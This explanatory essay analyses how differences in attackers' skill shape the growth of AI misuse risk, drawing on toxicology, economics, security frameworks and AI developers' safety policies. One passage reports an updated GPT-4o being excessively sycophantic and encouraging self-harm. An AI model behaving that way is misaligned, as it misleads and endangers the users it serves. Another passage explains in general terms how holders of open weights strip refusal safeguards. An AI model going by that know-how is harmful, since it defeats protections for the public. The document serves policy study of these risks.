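# Differences in attacker skill and how fast AI misuse risk grows

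## Personal thresholds and the total they add up to

AI misuse risk is the risk that people will deliberately use AI systems to do harm. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from NIST, the US government's standards institute, covers harm to public safety or national security, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and sexual images of children. According to NIST, the size of the risk depends on the model, on the motives, resources and constraints of the people who would misuse it, and on society's defences. NIST writes that a model can offer new methods of harm, make existing attackers more capable, or increase the number of people able to take part.

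How fast AI misuse risk grows is disputed. Would-be attackers differ in expertise, money and persistence, so the same AI may be enough for one and useless to another. One view is that total risk therefore rises gradually, because each better model enables some more attackers. Another is that the same few obstacles stop most attackers, so a single improvement enables many of them at once. A third is that lack of skill seldom held people back, and that willingness and persistence matter more.

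Capability means how much an AI system can do towards an attack. It is convenient to treat it as one rising quantity, though Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the progress of current systems "jagged" because they excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. Uplift is how much AI improves an attacker's results compared with the tools the attacker already had. If a model explains something that an attacker could learn just as well from any library, the uplift is nil, however alarming the answer looks. Experts have specialist training in the field that an attack draws on, and novices do not.

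### Releases that nobody can take back

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers learned in training, anyone can download. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast such a model with one that OpenAI ran on its own servers, GPT-4o. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found the new version excessively sycophantic and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than 3 million times a month from a single hosting site. Even if OpenAI stopped offering the file, existing copies would keep working.

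Open release also weakens the safeguards. A company that serves a model from its own machines can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Someone who holds the weights can switch off the filters and, with further training, remove the model's tendency to refuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts users into four tiers: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors on a par with an AI developer. Once one capable team strips the safeguards and republishes the model, ordinary users can run it without knowing how to remove the safeguards themselves, so a single release reaches every tier. The largest models are a partial exception because running and retraining them takes substantial computing power, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of those models to be concentrated among well-resourced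 actors.

The shape of the curve matters in practice because releasing a model's weights is irreversible. A developer might publish a stronger open-weight model every few months. If risk rises gradually, some release will let a handful of new people mount attacks. That harm is permanent, since those people keep the model, but it is limited, and the developer and governments can see from it that they should hold back the next model. If risk jumps, the last harmless release gives no sign of trouble, and the following one enables every would-be attacker at once. The developer could at least withdraw a hosted model after the first week of attacks.

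Even when risk grows gradually, early attacks are a less dependable warning than this picture suggests. Somebody has to notice them and connect them to the model, and a developer that has published its weights cannot see what people do with them. Governments may also be slow to respond. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026) finds that their responses to the spread of open models among malicious non-state actors have not kept pace with the technology.

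Testing before release is the other source of warning, and on a steep curve nearly all the warning has to come from it. Bengio and colleagues note that evaluators have to predict when a release would become dangerous, even though capabilities develop unpredictably and a release can't be undone. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger telling the Canadian House of Commons that present tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A developer can get some extra warning by releasing in stages. GLM-5.3 went first to vetted security partners, then to more users through a hosted service, and its weights were released only after the safety evaluations were complete. Until the weights were released, the developer could still reverse each stage.

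### From one attacker to all of them

An attacker's personal threshold is the level of AI capability at which that attacker first becomes able to carry out a given attack. The closest published idea is in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), by Carter Musheno of the technology programme at CSIS, a Washington think tank. Musheno calls the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor a "gate", and calls the expertise, money, equipment, materials, access and helpers that the actor brings to it a "ladder". AI supplies missing rungs, and an attacker's personal threshold is the capability at which it supplies all the rungs that attacker lacks. A state laboratory may lack one or two and a novice nearly all, so the same model creates different risks depending on who uses it.

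Some people will be unable to carry out certain attacks however capable the AI is. Musheno notes that a model may explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges or fissile material. Someone who lacks those, and couldn't get them with any amount of advice, effectively has an infinite threshold for an attack that requires them. The same person may have a low threshold for a cyberattack, which happens entirely on computers. Each threshold therefore applies to one attacker and one kind of attack, and a population has a different spread of thresholds for each kind.

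Required skill is the human skill an attacker still needs to carry out an attack with AI of a given capability. It falls as AI capability rises, and a person crosses their threshold when it has fallen to their own skill level. The spread of thresholds therefore depends on how skill varies among attackers and how quickly AI lowers the required skill.

Personal thresholds are easy to confuse with the thresholds used in AI policy. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of policy threshold. A capability threshold is the level of capability beyond which a company or regulator deems a model too risky without further safeguards, while a risk threshold states directly what likelihood and severity of harm is too much. People set both of these, whereas a personal threshold is a fact about an attacker's situation that is usually unknown.

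Musheno's analysis stays with the individual actor. Adding actors together takes only a little arithmetic. Let *N* be the number of people who would carry out a certain attack if they could, and let *c* be the capability of the AI available to them. Each has a personal threshold, and each is able to attack once *c* has reached it. Write *F*(*c*) for the share of the *N* people whose thresholds are at or below *c*. The function *F* is the threshold distribution, and the number of able attackers is

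*N* · *F*(*c*).

The slope of this curve, the number of attackers gained per unit of capability, is *N* · *f*(*c*), where *f*(*c*) is the density of thresholds at capability *c*. The more people have thresholds near *c*, the steeper the curve is there. The curve can level off below *N* if some thresholds are infinite.

Attackers, however, gain capability in steps as new models are released, rather than smoothly. The capability increment, *d*, is the gain from one widely available model to the next. The number of people a new model newly enables is *N* · [*F*(*c* + *d*) − *F*(*c*)], which is the number whose thresholds lie between the old model's capability and the new one's.

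Two hypothetical groups of ten attackers can show how much the distribution of thresholds matters. In the first group, the thresholds are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. In the second, all ten attackers have a threshold of 6.

| Capability of the best available AI | Able attackers, thresholds 1 to 10 | Able attackers, all thresholds at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
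| 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

The two groups are the same size, their average thresholds are close (5.5 and 6), and AI of capability 10 enables everyone in both to attack. But each unit of capability enables one more person in the first group, while in the second the first five units enable nobody and the sixth enables all ten. An observer who saw no attacks at capability 5 would be right to feel reassured about the first group, where five people could already attack, but badly wrong to feel reassured about the second, where nobody could yet.

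The size of each increase in capability also matters. If the best available model goes from capability 3 straight to 8, the first group gains five attackers at once, even though its thresholds are evenly spread. Smaller increments would make the rise gradual again for that group, but not for the second, where even a step from 5.9 to 6 adds all ten attackers. For the rise to be gradual, attackers' thresholds must not only differ but be spread widely compared with the increment.

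The formula also holds *N* fixed. If better AI leads more people to consider an attack, *N* grows with *c*, and the curve can steepen even if the distribution of thresholds stays the same.

### Three readings of "gradual"

People who agree on every number in the table may still disagree about whether risk is rising gradually, because "gradually" can mean at least three things.

In the first sense, a rise is gradual if each capability increment adds few new attackers. This absolute count matters to whoever has to cope with the attacks. A police unit able to investigate twenty more cases a year, for example, cares whether the next model brings ten or a thousand. The count depends as much on the size of *N* as on the shape of *F*.

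On a second reading, a rise is gradual if each increment multiplies the number of able attackers by only a little more than one. This growth factor is *F*(*c* + *d*) divided by *F*(*c*), since *N* cancels out when it is fixed. People who extrapolate from recent experience would naturally use this reading, because a small factor makes the last model's record a fair guide to the next one's. It can contradict the first reading. When the spread-out group goes from one able attacker to two, the number doubles, though only one person is added. If 10,000 people are already able to attack, a model that increases the number by 5 per cent adds 500 more.

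Bengio and colleagues warn that modest increases in risk from successive open-weight releases can build up to a substantial total, even when each release looks acceptable by itself. If each release raises the existing risk by 20 per cent, ten releases bring it to about six times its original level. A developer who asks only what each new model adds to the existing ones could approve all ten.

The third reading is about whether anyone has enough time to act between the first incidents and large harm. Suppose large harm begins when five people are able to attack. In the spread-out group, AI must gain four units of capability after the first person becomes able to attack before the fifth does. That takes four years if AI gains one unit a year, but only one year if it gains one unit a quarter. A legislature might be able to act in four years but not in one, even though the curve is the same in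 both cases. In the group whose thresholds are all at 6, there is no time between the two points, however fast AI improves.

Hosted models may lengthen the interval. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, so misuse of a hosted model could be an early sign of what an open one will soon allow. It would probably understate the later misuse, because the hosted model's safeguards stop some people who could misuse an open model.

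### The number of attackers and the total risk

Risk usually means the likelihood of harm combined with its severity, and Koessler and colleagues also use the term this way. The aggregate curve plots total misuse risk against capability, so it depends on both, while *N* · *F*(*c*) is only a headcount.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) breaks the expected yearly damage from a type of cyberattack into four factors: how many actors attempt it, how often each of them tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. The researchers built nine such models and estimated how each factor changes as AI scores higher on tests of hacking ability. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated damage above what it would be with little or no AI, and no single factor explained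 the increases. The exact figures deserve little weight because human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, language models standing in for experts supplied the rest, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on them. The breakdown is still useful because it shows how the factors multiply. If better AI doubles both the number of able attackers and how often each one tries, expected damage quadruples. Total expected damage can therefore accelerate sharply even if the number of attackers grows only linearly.

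### A scale for operations

Studies of AI misuse often describe attackers with a five-level scale of "operational capacity". Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, devised the scale for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how to protect AI models from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definition of each level, which sets a rough upper limit on people, time and money.

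| Level | Typical case | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates; insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million |
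| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

Insiders are in OC3 despite having far fewer resources than a syndicate, because their access makes up for that and defending against them costs about as much as defending against one.

The scale is a poor substitute for a distribution of thresholds. Its levels mark points on a continuum, as the researchers at RAND stress, and the points are very unevenly spaced. The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3. Attackers sorted into these five levels would seem to become capable in five jumps even if their thresholds were smoothly spread. The scale also combines funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and prior access into one dimension, whereas Zhang separates six: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure,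 money and time horizon. Two attackers at the same level may lack different things, and an AI that writes excellent code will help an attacker who can't program far more than one who is short of money.

Most importantly, the scale classifies operations, not people. OC1 includes experienced hackers when they attack indiscriminately, and OC2 includes capable groups when they work on low-priority jobs. A gang that carries out a careless mass attack during a months-long operation against a bank appears on the scale twice, at OC1 and OC3, but counts only once in *N*.

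## The case that risk rises gradually

Individual attackers may become dangerous suddenly while the whole population of attackers becomes dangerous slowly. That is the core of the argument for a gradual rise. Nobody appears to have published it in full for AI misuse, but toxicologists, economists and writers on AI policy have worked out its parts. It needs five premises:

1. Each attacker has a sharp personal threshold for a given attack. Below it they cannot carry out the attack, and from it upwards they can.
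2. Thresholds differ widely among the people who would attack.
3. Each new widely available model raises capability by only a small fraction of that spread.
4. Attackers act independently, so one person's becoming able to attack makes nobody else more able or more willing.
5. Harm adds up: twenty able attackers do about twice as much harm as ten.

If all five hold, each new model adds only a small part of the total risk that AI could eventually bring.

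Assuming that each attacker has a sharp threshold favors the opposing view, because an attacker's chance of success more likely rises over a range of AI capability than jumps from zero to certainty. A gradual rise for each attacker would make total risk rise even more smoothly, but under this argument total risk rises gradually even if the thresholds are sharp.

The argument depends mainly on premises 2 and 3, and neither is enough without the other. The share of attackers whom a new model enables is at most the size of the capability increment multiplied by the highest density of thresholds. If that density never exceeds 10 per cent of attackers per unit of capability, a model that adds half a unit can enable at most 5 per cent of them, but one that adds eight units could enable 80 per cent.

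The independence premise keeps the curve fixed as AI improves. If the first person able to attack turns the method into a tool and shares it, many other people's thresholds drop at once. The last premise, which converts the number of attackers into an amount of harm, fails for any attack so destructive that one success is a catastrophe, because the risk then depends on the chance that anyone succeeds.

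### Lethal doses

Toxicologists have studied populations with this structure since at least the 1930s. Bliss (1935), in *The Calculation of the Dosage-Mortality Curve*, described an animal's susceptibility to a poison by its individual lethal dose, the smallest dose that would kill it. This dose corresponds to a personal threshold for AI misuse, the lowest level of AI capability that would make a person able to attack.

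Experimenters can rarely measure one animal's lethal dose, since an animal that dies might have died of less. Instead, they usually give different doses to similar groups of animals and count the deaths. Each dose kills every animal whose lethal dose is at or below it, so the shares killed at successive doses show how these thresholds are distributed. Plotted against dose, the share killed nearly always forms an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly where almost none or almost all of the animals die and fastest where about half do.

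Bliss inferred the spread of lethal doses from the deaths at each dose. Suppose a fumigant kills 20 of 40 beetles at one concentration and 38 of 40 at a higher one. If lethal doses follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, a 50 per cent kill puts the lower concentration at the average lethal dose, and a 95 per cent kill puts the higher one 1.645 standard deviations above it. Bliss added 5 to the number of standard deviations to avoid negative numbers and called the results probits, here 5 and 6.645. Plotted against dose, the probits form a straight line if lethal doses do follow a bell curve, and a shallow line means that the animals differ widely. In the great majority of cases, the line was straight only when the horizontal axis showed the logarithm of the dose, which suggests that susceptibility varies by multiples rather than by equal amounts.

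Probit analysis became a standard method, but nobody can run it on attackers. A toxicologist knows how many beetles were in the jar and can count the survivors, but most would-be attackers stay out of sight. Capability also has no natural unit like the milligram for doses. Stretching one part of a capability scale and compressing another can turn the same S-curve into a straight line or a sudden jump. The number of people a model enables beyond those its predecessor enabled doesn't depend on the scale, so "gradual" has to mean gradual per release or per year.

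Even then an S-curve can be gradual in one sense and steep in another. Take 10,000 would-be attackers with normally distributed thresholds, and let each new model raise capability by a quarter of a standard deviation. No model ever enables more than about 1,000 new people, a tenth of the total. But consider the bottom of the curve, starting three standard deviations below the average:

| Models released since the start | Able attackers | Growth from one model to the next |
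|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | – |
| 1 | 30 | 2.2 times |
| 2 | 62 | 2.1 times |
| 3 | 122 | 2.0 times |
| 4 | 228 | 1.9 times |

The number of capable attackers roughly doubles with every release. This is fast growth, even though the early releases add few new attackers. The five premises support the claim that risk rises gradually only if risk is measured by the number of new attackers rather than by the growth rate.

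### Can a population lack a threshold when every member has one?

Toxicologists have also argued most about the bottom of the curve, because experiments are too small to detect effects that occur in one person in 100,000. For most causes of cancer, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) long assumed that risk shrinks in proportion to the dose and disappears only at zero. For other harms, it assumed that the body can handle small amounts, and it set a reference dose that was likely to carry no appreciable risk.

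*Science and Decisions* (2009), a National Research Council report that the EPA requested on its methods, challenged this division. It argued that a population may have no safe dose even if each person in it has one. People's thresholds vary widely, and many people already have diseases or exposures to other chemicals that add to the new chemical's effect. Some of them are therefore close to falling ill before the new exposure begins, so a tiny dose makes a few of them ill, and twice the dose makes about twice as many ill. One of the report's examples is fine particles in the air, which can worsen existing heart and lung disease.

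Phosgene, a gas that damages the airways, shows what difference this makes. From tests on rats, the committee estimated that long-term exposure to 85 micrograms per cubic metre would give 10 per cent of people inflamed and scarred airways. About 6 per cent of children have asthma, so a large group may already be vulnerable, and the committee assumed that the risk falls in a straight line from that point to zero at zero exposure. On that assumption, the EPA's reference level of 0.3 micrograms per cubic metre would harm roughly one person in 3,000.

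Rhomberg, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception*, rejected this as a general rule. A widely cited diagram had suggested that each further source of difference between people flattens the dose-response curve, until it becomes a straight line. Rhomberg and colleagues replied that the diagram was only an illustration and that the mathematics gives a different result. Sources of sensitivity multiply, so a threefold difference in how much of a chemical people absorb and a fivefold difference in how they break it down make a fifteenfold difference together. The product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms form a bell curve. More variation makes the dose-response curve broader, but it stays S-shaped and almost flat near zero.

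Rhomberg and colleagues were also unpersuaded by the argument from existing disease, which works only if some people are on the verge of illness and others are spaced closely behind them, all the way back to the healthy. They doubted that most diseases fit this pattern, because living bodies actively resist small disturbances. If the argument held everywhere, they wrote, a millionth of a gram of aspirin would cause gut bleeding in at least some people.

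The critics are right about variation. The National Research Council's own models also show risk falling to almost nothing at low doses when thresholds vary but the chemical doesn't add to an existing burden. The dispute over existing disease has no general answer because it depends on the chemical and the illness.

The lesson about variation applies directly to attackers. Wide differences in skill spread the rise in risk over a broader range of AI capability, but they don't make it steady, and risk may still rise little for a long stretch at the start.

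Whether AI can improve for a while without enabling more attackers depends on how many people are already almost able to carry out an attack, which probably differs by type of attack. Many people commit online fraud and break into computers without AI. Where many succeed and skill varies continuously, many others presumably fall just short, so even a slight improvement in AI should enable some of them. But hardly anyone has carried out a biological attack with mass casualties. The people closest to being able to may still lack much of what they need, in which case several generations of models could pass without enabling any of them. The absence of attacks during that time would then be weak evidence about the risk from the next model.

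The critics' point about the body's resistance applies only loosely to AI misuse. A target's defences, such as a spam filter or a routine security update, may completely cancel out a slight improvement in an attack, but nothing in would-be attackers themselves cancels out small amounts of help.

Rhomberg and colleagues also warn that errors in measuring people's exposure make a sharp threshold look like a gentle slope. The same warning applies to a risk curve drawn from records of real attacks. Investigators of an AI-assisted attack may not know which model the attacker used, or may assume it was the newest. If they assign enough attacks to the wrong capability level, a sudden jump in the number of able attackers will look like a gradual rise.

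The toxicology precedent is weakest in its assumption that individuals respond independently. Toxicologists can assume this with little difficulty, because a dose that kills one beetle doesn't affect a beetle in another jar, but attackers can teach, recruit and imitate one another.

### Farmers and machines

Economists use nearly the same model to explain why a useful invention takes years to spread. Paul David applied it to the mechanical reaper, which farmers in the American Midwest adopted in the 1850s. A reaper cost about the same whatever the size of the farm but saved more labour on a larger one, so it paid for itself only on farms above a certain size. As harvest labour became more expensive relative to the machine, that minimum size fell. Stephen Davies later extended the approach to new industrial processes in Britain. Economists call such explanations probit models, after the toxicologists'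 method.

Suppose, for illustration, that a reaper costs 50 dollars a year and saves a dollar an acre. Farms of 50 acres or more buy one. If the cost falls to 40 dollars, the only new buyers are farms between 40 and 50 acres. Each farmer either buys a reaper or doesn't, but total sales follow the distribution of farm sizes and rise over the years in a slow S-curve. In the same way, each time AI lowers the skill an attack requires, the only people newly able to carry it out are those just below the old requirement.

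This parallel fits attackers better than the poison example does, because it concerns people who choose to use a tool. But economists can derive the same S-curve from a population of identical buyers who learn about the invention from one another. Few know of it at first, the news spreads fastest when half have heard, and it slows when hardly anyone is left to tell. A slow S-shaped rise in AI-assisted attacks could therefore come from varied thresholds or from imitation. If thresholds explain the rise, it should stall when AI stops improving, whereas imitation would continue with the models that attackers already have.

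Reapers also spread slowly in large part because prices and wages changed slowly. The five premises limit how much risk each model adds, but not how often models arrive.

### Warning and time to adapt

If the argument holds, early incidents can serve as warnings, and society can adapt between one model and the next. But both conclusions depend on assumptions beyond the argument's five premises.

The first people AI enables are relatively skilled, because they needed the least help. Their attacks may look much like attacks that experts were already carrying out, so the earliest warnings could be the hardest to recognise. The number of able attackers can also grow while a government prepares its response. In the example of 10,000 attackers, suppose that models arrive every three months and that a government needs a year to notice the problem, agree on a remedy and put it in place. The government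 will have designed the remedy for 14 able attackers, but there will be 228 by the time it takes effect.

History gives some reason to expect adaptation. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) notes that society typically adapts to the risks of a new technology over time. It recommends adaptation as a complement to changing what AI systems can do.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner explains why there might be time to prepare. The cost of training the very best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. A dangerous ability therefore appears first in a few expensive models and becomes widely available later. Toner calls the interval an "adaptation buffer", during which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Her examples include helping operators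 of critical infrastructure improve security, screening access to key biological materials, and stockpiling protective equipment, though she presents them as a sketch by a non-expert. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and researchers can do so by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier.

Toner does not argue from differences in attackers' skill. Her buffer would exist even if every attacker had the same threshold, because the warning comes from tests of the leading models, before widespread attacks begin. People who expect a gradual rise can also count on warning from the incidents themselves, but people who expect a jump have only the buffer, which may be short. Toner wrote that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the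 best open-weight models, which may need bigger machines than a laptop, trail the frontier by a year or less. Toner also warns that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer at all. She accepts that even one attack could be catastrophic, so she does not treat early attacks as lessons that do little harm.

How much control seems justified also depends on whether risk is expected to rise gradually or suddenly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* accepts that AI poses misuse risks but stresses how much exceptional measures require. Controlling nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was enforceable to some degree because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.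 A government can more easily justify starting with modest measures and tightening them as evidence comes in if each model adds only a little risk, because waiting for evidence isn't safe when one model might add most of the risk.

Restricting access can undermine the gradual rise. In the forum post *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk*, Ben_N (2026) passes on a concern of the AI forecaster Eli Lifland: if companies use their strongest models internally while the public sees weaker ones, society may get less warning and less time to adapt. A long restriction merges several small increases in publicly available capability into one large one. When a model that strong finally becomes widely available, it enables all at once the people whom intermediate models would have enabled one group at a time. The restriction still delays the risk, and whether the delay is worth the larger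 jump depends on whether anybody uses it to prepare.

Ben_N would begin with controls on physical steps, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, and would give defenders early access to new models. These measures suit dangers that take weeks to develop and involve visible purchases, because the authorities have a chance to step in. Open-weight models are the exception that worries Ben_N most, because by the time evidence of misuse appears, it may be too late to act. Ben_N therefore suggests that developers may have to pass stricter checks before publishing a model's weights than before offering the same model through a service they control.

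## The case that risk rises steeply

People who differ widely in skill can still have the same personal threshold. The argument for a gradual rise depends on AI adding to what attackers already know, so that those who know more need less help. If AI does the work for them, their knowledge stops mattering, and everyone who couldn't attack before becomes able to at the same time.

### When AI replaces skill

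In his essay *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that computers separated ability from skill. For most of history, he writes, people could do only what they had learned to do. In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier thinks this was partly bravado, but that whatever ability they had came from skill. "Script kiddies", by contrast, understood little about computers or security and ran attack tools that other people had written. As the tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew. Schneier argues that AI is now widening the gap between skill and ability much faster, because AI systems can increasingly carry out cyberattacks "with only minimal prompting".

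Two simple rules show what replacement does to thresholds. Give each attacker a skill *s*, the AI a capability *c* and the attack a difficulty *D*. If AI adds to skill, the attack succeeds when

*s* + *c* ≥ *D*,

and the attacker's personal threshold is *D* − *s*. Ten attackers with skills from 0 to 9, facing an attack of difficulty 10, have thresholds from 10 down to 1, and each unit of capability enables one more of them. If AI replaces skill, the attack succeeds when the better of the two is good enough:

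max(*s*, *c*) ≥ *D*.

Now all ten attackers have a threshold of 10. AI of capability 9 enables none of them, and AI of capability 10 enables them all, even though their skills vary as much as before.

Risk can rise steeply even if AI does only part of the job. Most attacks involve several tasks, and if nearly all attackers fail at the same one, they all have to wait for AI that can do it, however well or badly they do the others. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes, among the AI abilities the company considers most dangerous, the ability to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop new chemical and biological weapons. Without such AI, a well-funded team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Every team that lacks only the specialist therefore has the same threshold.

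AI has replaced more of the attacker's skill in some fields than in others. In August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached its "Critical" level for hacking. A model can reach that level by, for example, planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when the user supplies little more than a general goal. In biology, the evidence is mostly about knowledge. Pannu (2025) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that some language models outperform expert virologists on a test that includes the tacit knowledge people usually pick up through laboratory work. There is still a gap between answering questions about laboratory work and doing it, and experiments with novices are a better guide to how large that gap is.

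Schneier concedes that AI systems are all more effective when skilled attackers use them. That fits the addition rule but doesn't refute replacement, because an expert may do far more damage than a novice with the same model even if the model has already made both capable of attacking.

The history of script kiddies supports the steep view less than it seems to. Their numbers grew over decades, as tools improved and became easier to find. The growth was gradual because each tool replaced skill only for particular attacks. AI could follow the same course, replacing skill for one kind of attack this year and another the next. The risk from each kind would then jump, while total misuse risk rose in many smaller steps. But a general-purpose model can improve at many kinds of attack at once, which no hacking tool of the 1990s could do, and the jumps would then coincide.

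Attackers who all depend on the same tool also share its weaknesses. A reader commenting on Schneier's essay pointed out that a defence will stop either all script kiddies or none of them. Risk could therefore rise steeply when a gap lets them all in, then fall steeply if defenders find and close it in time.

### The crowd just below the experts

Even if AI only lowers the skill required, the number of able attackers may rise sharply, because there are few highly skilled people and many more just below them. Kevin Esvelt (2021), a professor at MIT, told the US House of Representatives a year before ChatGPT's release that many scientists, engineers and laboratory technicians already had the skills to obtain infectious viruses from published genome sequences. He said that in the United States, 25 people a day were earning doctorates in the life sciences or bioengineering, and more than two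 million people had earned an equivalent degree over the previous 30 years.

Only some of those two million could do the work in question, and the answer depends heavily on what fraction could. One in a hundred would be 20,000 people, while one in a thousand would be 2,000. Esvelt also gave an example of the required skill falling without help from AI, citing a freely available protocol whose stated aim was to let researchers from other backgrounds master a technique.

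Tens of millions of people have undergraduate degrees in science or engineering, far more than have doctorates. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million at every level of training would attempt a mass-casualty attack if able to. A few hundred leading specialists would almost certainly include no such person, two million people with doctorates would include about two, and 30 million graduates would include about 30. Most of the risk would therefore arrive when AI lowered the required skill to that of an ordinary graduate. If one generation of models did that, the number of people both willing and able to attack would rise from about two to more than 30.

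The true rate of harmful intent may also be higher among people with less training. Schneier thinks murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare because the long process of acquiring those skills also instils a code of ethics. It may also be that people intent on harm seldom last through ten years of training. In either case, people who gain ability without skill have not gone through the training that makes such attackers rare. Training does not stop everyone, however. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*, Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported such weapons. Their work may have had another purpose, but their training had not kept them from doing it.

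When many potential attackers have less skill than the experts, risk accelerates as models lower the skill an attack requires. If each model lowers it only slightly, risk grows quickly but steadily, as at the bottom of an S-curve, and doesn't jump. A large fall in required skill between one model and the next is hard to reconcile with the view that risk rises gradually.

### Steady progress and sudden usefulness

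A large fall of that kind could happen even if the technology improves steadily, because an assistant that often makes mistakes is little use to someone who can't spot them. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A novice relies on AI for every step, while an expert needs it for five and never fails at the other 15.

| AI's success rate at each step | Novice's chance of completing the attack | Expert's chance |
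|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 33% |
| 90% | 12% | 59% |
| 95% | 36% | 77% |
| 99% | 82% | 95% |

Even the weakest of these models helps an expert a good deal. AI that gets 80 per cent of steps right is practically worthless to a novice, and most of the novice's gain comes as that figure rises from 90 to 99 per cent.

In these figures, people become able to succeed at different times, because those who need help with more steps need more reliable AI. The expert reaches an even chance of success when the AI's error rate falls to about 13 per cent per step, someone who needs help with ten steps at about 7 per cent, and the complete novice at about 3.4 per cent. If each new model halves the error rate, the novice reaches an even chance only two releases after the expert. Slower improvement would stretch that gap to several years.

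The example also assumes that nobody can repeat a failed step. If each step can be retried once, the novice's chance of success with the weakest model rises from 1 per cent to 44 per cent. Retrying is often easy in hacking, where a failure is usually obvious immediately. In a laboratory, a mistake may go unnoticed for weeks, and a novice may never work out what went wrong. Novices should therefore be able to hack with much less reliable AI than they would need for biological work.

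Some recent gains in capability have been large. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports OpenAI's results on a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest in which players look for text hidden in deliberately vulnerable systems. GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent that November. OpenAI linked the recent gains in part to models working for longer without supervision. These results don't measure how many people the newer model enabled to carry out attacks, but they are evidence against the premise that each new model adds only a small fraction of the capability that separates experts from novices.

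### Danger defined for one kind of person

AI companies plan their safeguards around capability thresholds, many of which refer to a type of attacker. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, called the thresholds "tripwires". The first on his list was the ability to advise a nonexpert on producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI's policy at the time referred to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, and Google's referred to "amateur enablement".

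The wording has changed since then, but the approach has not. Besides Anthropic's policy, the current documents are OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers the models of Google DeepMind. For chemical and biological weapons they draw these lines:

| Company | Whom the AI would help | What it would help them do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "novice actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background)" | Create known biological or chemical threats, with meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 |
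| Anthropic | People with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | Make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Google | "low to medium resourced actors" | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI |

Google's threshold concerns an attacker's resources, so it could include an expert with few resources and exclude a novice with many. Its thresholds for nuclear and radiological weapons use the same wording.

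The crowd argument was part of Anthropic's reasoning. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic justified the threshold by saying that the capability "could greatly increase the number of actors" able to cause such damage, and that there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match. In 2025 Anthropic also decided that the safeguards for this danger need not stop certain insiders from stealing a model. It explained that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees who might manage a theft made little difference to that.

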